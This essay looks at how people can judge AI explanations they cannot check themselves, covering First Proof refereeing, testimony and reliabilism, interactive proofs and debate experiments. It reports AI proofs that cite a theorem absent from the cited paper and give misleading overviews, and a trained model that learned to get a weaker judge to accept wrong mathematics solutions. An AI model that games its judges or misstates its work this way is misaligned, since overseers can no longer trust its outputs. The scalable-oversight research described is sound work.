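Most of the people in these experiments were amateurs. The First Proof project, in which mathematicians set AI systems research problems that they have solved but not published, is a good test of whether experts do better. In the first batch, in February 2026, publicly available AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up when experts reviewed them, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. A confident tone was no evidence that a proof was correct. OpenAI asked experts about its own attempts and concluded that six were probably right, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of them.

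The second batch was more formal. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how 30 mathematicians refereed 39 solutions from four AI systems in June 2026, most of them at a two-day meeting at Harvard. Two or three specialists read each solution without knowing which system had written it. They asked for minor revisions if they were sure that a competent mathematician could fix any mistakes and that nobody would need to check the corrections. Five solutions were essentially flawless, 12 needed minor revisions, three needed major revisions and 19 were rejected.

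The referees caught some mistakes that would have fooled most readers. One solution, about an equation with random noise, cited a theorem as if it held everywhere. The theorem holds only "almost everywhere", which allows for some exceptions, and the whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. Another solution deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem it quoted from an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed, but someone who did not know the paper would have had to look it up to find the mistake.

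Abouzaid and colleagues also found that the AI systems tended to work through the routine parts of an argument in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest steps, sometimes only citing "standard arguments". This makes spot checks unreliable. If a proof has 100 steps and five are bad, a reader who checks ten steps at random will find nothing wrong about 58% of the time, and will probably think the author was careful.

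Sometimes the experts reached their own limits. One solution relied on a supposedly known fact about matroids, which are abstract structures that generalise independence in geometry, but the referees established that the fact was not in the literature. After spending a long time trying to work out whether it was true, they thought that it probably was, but that a proof would take substantial work. So they could tell that the argument was incomplete without knowing whether its conclusion was right. On another problem, a referee said that the approach was correct, but that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair the write-up.

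Correct proofs were not always good explanations. One correct solution included an overview of its strategy that a referee called misleading at best and possibly false. The overview played no part in the proof, so the solution still passed. But a reader who relied only on the overview would have accepted a true conclusion with a misleading idea of how the proof worked. Referees found another solution correct and complete, but so technical and poorly motivated that one of them thought it very hard to check line by line.

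In the third batch, in October 2026, the organisers marked correctness and exposition separately. They also gave negative marks for wrong solutions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this makes the burden of reading a bad proof part of the score. The best system, ProofCouncil, got nine of the ten problems right but earned full marks for exposition on only four. A third of its responses had negative average scores for exposition, according to First Proof (2026). A mathematician who finds one of its proofs hard to follow therefore has little reason to think the proof is wrong.

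### Experts without an agreed standard

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) examined how well experts judge work when they have no agreed standard like the one mathematicians have for proofs. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged 135 proposals for research in that field, written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, working alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

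Researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, where chance would give 50%. But when researchers were strongly confident, their judgements matched those of the other pair more often after the discussions (68%) than before (59%). The samples are small, with only 65 comparisons behind the 68%, but the result fits what Rozenblit and Keil found. People seem to know better how much they understand after having to explain themselves.

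Baig and colleagues used these judgements to build a test for AI models. They kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about after discussion. They estimate that other experts agree with that researcher's choice 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The 77% covers only pairs that one researcher found clear, so it is weak evidence of how often experts agree on a typical pair.

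Recordings of the discussions show that 17% of the disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 6% because both found the text confusing. Better writing and more careful reading might fix most of these. But 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and another 21% from different views about how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. Two experts can disagree in these ways even if both understand a proposal perfectly. Agreement would not show that they were right either, because nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones work.

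### Where nobody knows the answer

All of these studies depend on someone who knows as much as the judge or more. Weisberg and her colleagues could write circular explanations because they knew what a good one looked like. Baer's team invented the rule that participants had to discover. The second First Proof batch used problems whose authors already had proofs of at most eight pages, and its referees were specialists who could follow most of what they read.

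Even the answers that experts supply can be wrong. FrontierMath is a set of 350 difficult mathematics problems that experts wrote to test AI systems. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a review by the research group Epoch AI that found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch revised 135 and removed 12.

Researchers also tend to leave out the cases that experts found hardest to judge. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test for AI proof checkers based on the second First Proof batch. Its designers dropped every solution from one error-prone system and every solution on which the referees disagreed, which left 16 of the original 39. This makes sense because the test needs an answer key, and TASTE filtered its pairs for much the same reason. But as a result, the best measurements of judgement come from the clearest cases. Meanwhile, as Tao notes, dozens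 of AI-written proofs have accumulated on a website for problems posed by Paul Erdős, and experts have not yet offered to vouch for many of them.

Researchers could learn about harder cases by using weaker judges. For example, they could measure how often first-year students accept good and bad graduate-level proofs, which professors can tell apart. Experiments in which two AI systems debate in front of a less informed judge rely on a similar gap in knowledge. By widening the gap, researchers could see how quickly the ratio in the odds formula falls towards 1. To apply the result to explanations that professors can't follow either, they would have to assume that the trend continues.

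In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean could replace a professor as the judge of correctness. Experimenters could take a formal proof that nobody understands, introduce errors into some copies so that Lean rejects them, and have an AI system write up each version in prose. If mathematicians found the flawed versions as convincing as the sound one, their conviction would not be evidence that proofs of that kind are correct. The experimenters would first have to check that the errors survived in the prose, since the AI system might fix a broken step as it wrote.

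## Trusting an explanation because of its source

A driver who can't judge her mechanic's explanation can still ask whether he is usually right about such problems. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists beliefs he holds without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

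### Relying on other people's reasons

Hardwig argues that such beliefs can be rational. If the driver has good reasons to believe that the mechanic has good reasons for his diagnosis, she has good reasons to believe it too, even if she couldn't follow his reasons. She would often be less rational if she insisted on making up her own mind, because her investigation would be cruder than his.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, who had searched more than two million photographs for 47 events involving a rare kind of particle. Many of them would not have known how the team arrived at a given number. He concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it or fully understanding it, or only the group knows it.

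So a judge may be able to learn by testimony that an explanation is correct, though this won't make her understand why. But Hardwig adds that a chain of people who rely on each other must end with someone who has the evidence. When the explainer is a machine, there may be no such person, and the judge then needs some other reason to think that the machine's grounds are good.

### Agreement, credentials and interests

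Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. Besides listening to them argue, he discusses four less direct kinds of evidence: whether other experts agree, what credentials each expert has, whether either has a reason to be biased, and how often each has been right before.

Agreement is worth less than it seems if the experts are not independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. In terms of the odds formula, the first expert's opinion multiplies the odds by some ratio, and a second expert who agrees multiplies them again by

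P(second agrees if first is right) / P(second agrees if first is wrong)

If a follower would agree with a guru whether the guru is right or wrong, his agreement doesn't add evidence that the guru is right. He is equally likely to agree in both cases, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1. The ratio is also 1 for someone who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time, if the rate is 40% whether the guru is right or wrong.

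Agreement among copies of one AI model, like agreement among the guru's followers, adds little evidence. Suppose a judge starts at even odds that an explanation is correct, and one system's endorsement multiplies those odds by 9, raising her belief to 90%. Agreement from an equally good and fully independent system should raise it to about 99%, but agreement from an exact copy should leave it at 90%. A different model trained on much of the same text might agree 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, so its agreement would raise her belief only to about 93%. Running one model several times can expose random slips but not a mistake it makes every time, so agreement among its runs is weaker evidence than agreement among the separately written Lean checkers.

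Credentials depend on examiners who can judge the work. A medical board can certify a surgeon because its members know surgery. People can also test a machine with more knowledge than they have, but only with questions whose answers they can mark. A perfect score would show that the machine is good at similar questions, but it might not show even that if the answer key contains mistakes, as FrontierMath's did.

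Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a review of studies of new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A machine has no financial interest of its own, but its developer has a product to sell, and training can have much the same effect as an interest. For example, training on human approval can make a model better at getting wrong answers accepted. A reader can often find out who funded a drug trial, but even developers may not know what tendencies their training has produced. If developers all train their systems in similar ways, the same bias may affect every system the judge could consult.

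### Track records

Goldman argues that a layperson can use an expert's track record even if she couldn't judge the expert's answers when they were given, because a question can be too hard for her at one time and easy later. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone can work out today whether this is true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to look up and see.

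Successes of this kind are strong evidence because they are hard to achieve by luck. Suppose a layperson thinks there is a 1% chance that a stranger can predict eclipses. The stranger then names the day of next year's eclipse, which he couldn't have looked up. A guesser would pick the right day about one time in 365, so if the stranger is right, the layperson's confidence in his ability should rise to about 79%. If he is right again the following year, it should rise above 99.9%. She can then be confident that he has some way of predicting eclipses, even if she doesn't know what it is.

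People can also judge expertise by whether a repair succeeds. Someone who doesn't know how to fix an air conditioner can tell whether it runs after a technician has worked on it. But track records are often unavailable when people need them. Goldman notes that a juror can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

Some machines have track records of this kind. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and laboratories can later measure some of those shapes. But a track record covers only the system that made the predictions. Goldman thinks it is reasonable to trust people trained by a proven expert, since they probably learned the expert's methods. This reasoning gives less support for trusting a new version of a model, because the company may have trained it on different data or with different rewards.

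### From answers people can check to answers they can't

A source's track record contains only answers that somebody could check, but a judge may want to rely on it for an answer that nobody can check. Philip Kitcher's *Real Realism* defends this kind of inference using the history of the telescope. People in Venice could check what Galileo's telescope showed of a distant ship by waiting for the ship to reach port, but they had no similar way to check the moons it showed around Jupiter. The telescope's success with ships is still a reason to believe that the moons exist, provided there is no reason to think that it works differently when pointed at the sky.

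Kitcher called this the Galilean strategy and thought it could justify inferring from a theory's success that the theory is true. Magnus (2003), in *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy*, rejects that inference but thinks the strategy supports belief in many unobservable things in other ways.

With AI systems, there is often reason to think that the cases people can't check are different, because they are harder. Suppose a system has answered 1,000 questions that people could check and got 990 right. It has also answered 1,000 harder questions that nobody can check. Its record would be the same whether it got 95% or 30% of the harder questions right. The record supports its answers to the harder questions only if the judge has some reason to think that its accuracy carries over to them.

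An AI system also differs from a telescope, which works the same way whether or not anyone can check the image. Training on human approval may make a system accurate where people would notice a mistake and merely convincing where they wouldn't. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, point out that even a system more accurate than human researchers may not stay accurate in new areas, and that people can't confirm its accuracy there by relying wholly on the system itself.

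The best way to narrow the gap is probably to use more questions like the eclipse. People could record a system's answers to questions that no expert can answer today but that experiments will settle in a few years. Correct answers would show that the system can be right about things nobody could check when it answered.

Researchers could also sort the checkable questions by difficulty. A system whose accuracy stays at 99% from school exercises up to the hardest problems experts can grade is more likely to remain highly accurate on slightly harder problems than one whose accuracy has already fallen to 70%.

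A third option is to choose some of the unchecked answers at random and check them thoroughly, even if each one takes a team of specialists a year. If 50 randomly chosen answers all prove correct, it is unlikely that more than about 6% of the whole set is wrong, because with a higher error rate, more than 95% of such samples would contain a mistake. This doesn't help with answers that nobody could check with any amount of effort, so the judge has to extrapolate to those from the answers that can be checked.

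### Trusting a process that nobody can survey

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity" for computer simulations, which usually go through far more steps than anyone could inspect. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, quote his definition: a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which they interpret as the steps that justify the result. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Boge and Paul Grünke added the term "fundamentally opaque" for a process whose relevant elements no one can know. Opacity differs from cognitive closure because a simulation can be opaque just by being long, even if every step is simple arithmetic.

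Durán and Formanek think a person can be justified in believing the result of a computer simulation without surveying every step, as long as the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. If surveying every step were required, nobody could reasonably believe a weather forecast. They call their view computational reliabilism and adapt it from a more general theory of Goldman's, along with his example of an espresso machine. One good cup might be luck, but if a reliable machine made it, the next will probably be good too, and the customer doesn't need to know how the machine works to expect that.

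But she does need some evidence that the machine is reliable, and Durán and Formanek suggest four sources for simulations:

- Programmers can verify that the software solves its equations correctly, and scientists can validate its results against measurements.
- Researchers can see whether models built in different ways give the same result.
- The methods may have a history of success or failure.
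- Experts can use their knowledge of the subject to assess the simulation.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and argues that accuracy alone does not make an algorithm reliable. His main example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using about 1,850 identity photographs. It scored about 0.95 on a standard test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to about chance, which suggested that it had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still thinks nobody should believe a man is a criminal because the network classifies him as one, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection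 with what is known about either. He therefore wants three kinds of evidence: technical performance, a proper basis in scientific knowledge and practice, and testing and debate by other researchers.

One objection to computational reliabilism is that the methods people use to establish a system's reliability might be unreliable themselves. Durán and Formanek accept that a researcher should be able to give reasons for trusting her methods, but they leave open where the chain of reasons ends. Goldman's eclipse example suggests that it could end with a result anyone can see. It is much less clear how the chain could end if nobody can check the results.

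It is also unclear which cases should count towards a system's reliability. *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* points out that an AI system may be reliable over a substantial range of inputs but unreliable over all possible ones. Durán mentions IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for cancer patients. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations closely matched the judgement of local doctors. He accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, and admits he can't yet say how to weigh different signs of reliability when they conflict. The theory therefore gives a judge little guidance when a system has an impressive accuracy score but an expert is sceptical.

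Koskinen (2023) makes a different objection in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*. Scientists who depend on work they can't check need to trust each other, not just rely on each other, and on the usual view only people who can be held accountable can be trusted in this sense. If a system is essentially opaque, there may be nobody who can be held accountable for what it does. Ortmann's *Of Opaque Oracles* replies that scientists rely on AlphaFold2 without needing this kind of trust. *Living with Uncertainty* argues that developers can be responsible even for opaque systems, and that some uncertainty is inevitable in purely human science too.

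Ortmann's reply seems right for a protein whose shape a laboratory can measure, because the measurement will expose a mistake whether or not anyone is accountable for it. Accountability matters more when no measurement will be made, because a scientist who could lose her reputation has a reason to be careful even where others can't check her work. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) adds that people can't assess a system's reliability without considering who will use it and what is at stake. For example, an error rate that is acceptable for suggesting experiments may be too high for choosing treatments.

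Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, defend a more cautious form of the reliabilist view. The radio telescopes that photograph black holes collect such sparse data that many very different images would fit them, so astronomers need algorithms to choose among the images. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can establish that an opaque algorithm is reliable without knowing how it works, but should trust it only where other methods provide independent checks. This is sensible advice where such checks exist, but it doesn't support trusting an explanation that only one machine can produce and nothing else can check.

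### Good predictions and good explanations

For much of its history, Ptolemy's astronomy would have passed Goldman's test. Astronomers who believed that the sun goes round the earth could predict eclipses, and anyone could see that their predictions were right. A layperson could usually have trusted them about the next eclipse, but not about how the heavens are arranged. They thought that Mars sometimes seems to move backwards because it travels on a small circle whose centre circles the earth, when in fact this happens because the earth overtakes it.

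A source's record of reliable predictions is therefore a reason to believe its next prediction, but a much weaker reason to believe the explanation that comes with it. For some purposes the prediction is enough. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) argues that opacity reduces scientists' control only over a narrow set of goals, since people who just want accurate predictions can test them against the standards of their field. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) holds that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, although it doesn't reveal the principles behind its success.

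Knowing how a model works doesn't explain the events it predicts either. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a model that predicts perfectly, together with a perfectly accurate account of how it works, does not show how the world works. For example, an accurate account of a program that predicted storms from a barometer would not reveal what causes storms. To learn that, people need outside evidence, such as an independent theory, experiments on the weather itself, or similar systems whose workings they already know.

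The same problem arises in medicine. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used a BenevolentAI system to search for existing drugs that might help patients. The system identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug. According to Durán, the system's map of the biology linked the drug both to proteins that help the virus enter cells and to others that carry the signals behind inflammation. In large trials, baricitinib later reduced deaths among hospital patients. The prediction succeeded, but the trials could not show which effect saved lives, because a patient who takes the drug gets both.

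Computational reliabilism could in principle justify belief in explanations too. If a system's explanations have usually been correct, that is a reason to believe its next one. But people would have to establish that record by testing the explanations, not just the system's results. A mechanic who always replaces the carburettor, the battery and the spark plugs will fix most cars, even if his diagnoses are wrong. To test a diagnosis, somebody would have to replace only the part he blamed and see whether the car still stalled.

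Researchers could build such a record for a machine by giving it problems whose causes they know. Engineers could plant faults in a power station's control system, for example, and count how often the machine identifies the right one. They should include faults with similar symptoms, so that the machine can't succeed just by recognising that something is wrong. Even if it scored well, researchers would not know whether it does as well with causes that people could not have planted.

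For natural phenomena, the most useful tests are those for which rival explanations predict different results. In Ptolemy's system, Venus is always closer to the earth than the sun is, so it should never look nearly full. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus has a full set of phases, like the moon. This was stronger evidence against Ptolemy's system than a thousand successful eclipse predictions would have been for it. It didn't prove that the earth moves, because Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the earth, predicts the same phases. A machine's explanation deserves more trust each time it passes a test that a serious rival fails, but a judge who can't follow the explanation may not know what its rivals are.

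The closest counterpart to the eclipse is an explanation that nobody can follow when the machine produces it but that people later work out for themselves. If experts eventually understood 40 of a system's explanations and found that 38 had identified the real causes, that would be good evidence that the next one has too. But experts would probably work out the easiest explanations first, so the record would be weakest as evidence about the ones they still don't understand.

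## Questioning a stronger explainer

Besides checking an explainer's record, a judge can question it about the claim she doubts. In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the geneticist Simon Myers recommend that people question opaque AI systems much as they question each other. A questioner can ask for reasons, change an assumption to see whether the answer changes, and bring up earlier answers that conflict. Chater and Myers don't assume that the system reports its reasons accurately, since both people and machines often produce plausible reasons after the fact. They also warn that a capable system might pass every check and still be unreliable.

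A driver who cross-examines her mechanic may still not catch him lying, because a careful liar can keep his story consistent. For some precise claims, however, computer scientists have found questions that no liar can prepare for.

### A test with a secret coin

A mathematical graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs have the same structure if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. Suppose an explainer claims that graphs A and B differ in structure. A might be a ring of six points, and B two separate triangles. Each has six points, six lines and two lines at every point. These two are easy to tell apart, but if the graphs had thousands of points, the judge might have no practical way to check the claim.

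If the graphs had the same structure, the explainer could prove it with a certificate that matches each point of A with a point of B. There is no equally obvious certificate that no such match exists. In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a test that works without one:

1. The judge secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. She shuffles the labels on the points of the graph she chose and shows the explainer the result.
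3. She asks which graph she started with.

If the claim is true, an explainer that can recognise the structures will always answer correctly. If it is false, a shuffled copy of A looks exactly like a shuffled copy of B, so the explainer can only guess. It has a ½ chance of being right once and a 2⁻ᵏ chance of being right k times in a row. For 20 rounds, that is about one in a million.

By the odds formula, 20 correct answers multiply the judge's odds by about a million. Even if she initially gave the claim only one chance in a thousand, she should now be about 99.9% sure of it. A persuasive explainer can get a judge to accept wrong answers in prose, but persuasion doesn't help here, because if the claim is false, the explainer can't tell from the shuffled graph how the coin fell.

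The judge ends up sure that the claim is true but learns nothing about why. She already knew the right answer to each question she asked and could have written out the questions and answers herself, so she learns only that the explainer answered correctly.

### How far such tests reach

Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof, and the explainer in it the prover. Interactive proofs work for many problems besides those about graphs. Suppose a prover claims that a logical formula with 100 yes-or-no variables is true for exactly N of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of values. The judge can't check them all, but she can rewrite the formula as a polynomial g that equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The prover is then claiming that the values of g over all the combinations add up to N.

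The prover sends the judge a polynomial s(x), which it says is the sum of g over all the other variables when the first one equals x. She checks that s(0) + s(1) = N. Then she picks a random number r from a huge range and asks the prover to show that s(r) is right, a similar claim with one fewer variable. If N is wrong, any s that passes her check must be wrong too. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a false s almost certainly gives a false value at r, and the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. After 100 rounds, the judge needs only one value of g, which she can calculate.

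Adi Shamir extended this method in 1990 to prove IP = PSPACE, the theorem that two classes of questions are the same. IP contains the questions that a judge with limited time can settle by questioning a prover. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the next player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

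An interactive proof assumes a precise claim and a judge who makes no mistakes. An honest prover may fail if the judge leaves out a line while relabelling a graph, and a dishonest one may pass if her coin tosses are predictable. Most explanations of the world are not precise enough for this kind of test. To turn "worn insulation caused the fire" into a polynomial, someone would first have to decide what counts as a cause.

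### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers in short statements in ordinary language, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The person doesn't have to assess the whole argument, because each debater has a reason to point out the weakest step in the other's argument.

Suppose one AI system tells the driver that a faulty sensor makes her car stall, and another blames a leaking air hose. The first system's argument branches like this:

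- The car stalls on cold mornings because its temperature sensor is faulty.
  - The sensor reads too high when the engine is cold.
    - One morning it read 80°C before the engine started.
    - The engine was really at about 2°C.
  - The high reading makes the car stall.
    - The car's computer uses the reading to decide how much fuel to supply.
    - A cold engine can stall if it gets only as much fuel as a warm one needs.

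The second system accepts all the claims about fuel but denies that the sensor reads too high. When pressed further, it denies that anyone took the 80°C reading in the morning. The driver looks at the printout and sees that the mechanic took it at 5.40 p.m., just after she had driven home. She can now see that the first argument fails without knowing anything about fuel. She still doesn't know whether the hose is to blame, because that claim needs its own argument.

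Debate spares the judge much more work when the argument is large. If each claim splits into two for 20 levels, the bottom level has more than a million steps, but a debate follows a single path of 20 steps. Irving and colleagues showed that if both sides play perfectly, debate lets a judge with limited time settle any question in PSPACE. Without debate, she could settle only questions whose answers have a short certificate. They also tested debate on a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels. Its accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debaters chose the pixels.

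Whether debate works with people depends on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and only experiments can show that.

### Experiments with human judges

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges hard questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Two debaters who had read the story defended a right and a wrong answer and could reveal short quotations from it. Many of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges were no more accurate with debate than with a single adviser.

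The advantage returned with stronger AI debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing one adviser and 60% with no help. In tests with AI judges, they also made the debaters and advisers more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing. This made the judges more accurate in debates, where an equally persuasive opponent argued back, but less accurate when they heard only one adviser.

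The judges in both experiments could understand the text but didn't have it, so they could read the right passage for themselves once a debater quoted it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used AI models as judges on nine tasks, and debate beat a single adviser on all of them. In some tasks, the judge had all the information and was merely less capable, which is closer to the position of someone facing an explanation she can't follow. On those tasks, debate was at best slightly better than letting the judge answer alone.

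More recent experiments have used real-world claims. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about Covid-19, half of whom held mainstream views and half of whom were sceptical of the scientific consensus. Debate improved the judges' accuracy, while a single adviser did not. Judges who started with the right answer ended up wrong about half the time when the adviser argued against them.

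In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments with 507 participants in five experiments. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

| Experiment | Right before or without help | Right after one adviser | Right after debate |
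|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, unread stories | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, unread stories | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, Covid-19 | 63.2% (debate), 61.4% (adviser) | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, new technologies | 41.3% (debate), 51.3% (adviser) | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a verdict from a judge with 57.6% accuracy is weak evidence about which answer is correct, though those judges had improved significantly on their initial accuracy. If a judge is equally accurate whichever side is right, her verdict multiplies the odds that her chosen answer is correct by her accuracy divided by her error rate. This ratio is about 7 at 88% accuracy, but only about 1.4 at 57.6%. The experiments differ in too many ways to show exactly why their judges' accuracy differed. Still, debate led to the most accurate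 judgements where debaters could settle a dispute by showing the judge a passage of text.

Carro and colleagues found two ways to get more accurate judgements from their judges. When they combined judgements from small groups and gave more weight to confident members, the combined judgements were right 65.3% of the time. Individuals who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone in the same sample.

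### Is it better than believing the machine?

In most of these experiments the single adviser was wrong about half the time, so a judge who always believed it would have done no better than chance. Real AI systems are often much more accurate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this more realistic case in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people difficult questions, of which GPT-4 got 75% right, and told them the model was usually but not always correct. Some participants read arguments for both answers before they questioned the model. This made them more accurate where the model was wrong, but not overall. In another study, people checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones.

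Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, so the odds that its answer is correct are 19 to 1. A judge who is right in 88% of debates then hears a debate about the answer and rejects it. The odds should fall to about 2.6 to 1, which still leaves about a 72% chance that the system is right. She has good reason to look further, but not to assume that the system is wrong. The more reliable a system is, the more reliable a judge has to be before her verdict should overrule its answer.

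Developers may also use debate to train AI systems, often with another model as the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a critic respond to another model's solutions to coding and logic problems. The critic made the judge more accurate in three of five pairings of stronger debaters with weaker judges. In those three, the critic could recognise correct solutions better than the judge could, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to treat its objections as testimony rather than check them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost no benefit.

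Training can also teach debaters to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The model soon learned to get the judge to accept wrong solutions. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. But in early trials the critics learned to write very long critiques, which the judge favoured, and won almost every debate. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, although a longer critique might sometimes have been clearer.

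### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The most serious objection to debate came from Barnes and Christiano, who were trying to make it work. *Debate update* describes experiments in which people debated physics problems. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake.

Lucas knew that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was not prime long before Cole found its factors, which illustrates how this can happen. Suppose that in 1880 a dishonest debater had claimed that the number was prime. Any number that is not prime has a factor no larger than its square root, which here is about 12 billion. The debater could have split the claim in two:

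- The number has no factor between 2 and 6 billion.
- The number has no factor between 6 billion and its square root.

Lucas would have known that at least one of these claims was false, but not which. He would lose if he challenged the wrong one, and even if he guessed correctly, his opponent could split that range again. After about 34 splits the debate would reach a single number, and Lucas would have had roughly one chance in 12 billion of reaching the factor.

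Barnes and Christiano use a similar example, but they don't think it would fool anyone for long. Lucas could explain to the judge that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors, so his failure to find the mistake means little. They worry more about ordinary subjects, where dishonest arguments look like honest ones. A correct argument can also be long and depend on every step. If each of 1,000 steps has a 99.9% chance of being right, there is only a 37% chance that they all are. An opponent who says "there is probably a mistake somewhere" may be telling the truth or stalling, and the judge can't tell which.

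The problem is worst for explanations that use concepts the judge lacks. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer because of concepts and intuitions she has built up over years. To convince a layperson in a debate, she has to replace those concepts and intuitions with a much longer argument in simpler terms. That argument may have little to do with why she believes the answer, so her expertise may not help her find a mistake in it.

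### Estimating where the flaw might be

Theorists have tried to remove the need to find the flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates that an honest side can win with a realistic amount of computation. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, and the result may be far too long.

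*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two sides different jobs. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator only has to assign each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and labels its probability too high or too low. They repeat this with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. The further off the estimator's probabilities are, the greater the prover's reward, provided that the prover named the right direction.

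Suppose the prover in the debate about 2⁶⁷ − 1 splits the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. The estimator knows that one range does contain a factor, but not which, so it gives each claim a 99.9% chance of being true. It also says that exactly one claim is false, which gives the prover's conclusion no chance. If the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, it can't find a probability that is far off, so it earns almost nothing and the estimator wins without finding the flaw.

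Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can do this, on average, with little more computation than the prover uses. To show that an honest prover also wins, they need to assume that it can answer every smaller claim correctly and that its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only a small doubt about the whole. More precisely, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing.

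They give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two-thirds did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In the argument about 1,000 ranges, a single error overturns the conclusion. If one range chosen at random contains a factor, each part has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ is 1,000. The number of debates needed for useful training grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels of splitting. With five levels, that is about a thousand debates if ρ is 4, but about 100,000 if ρ is 10.

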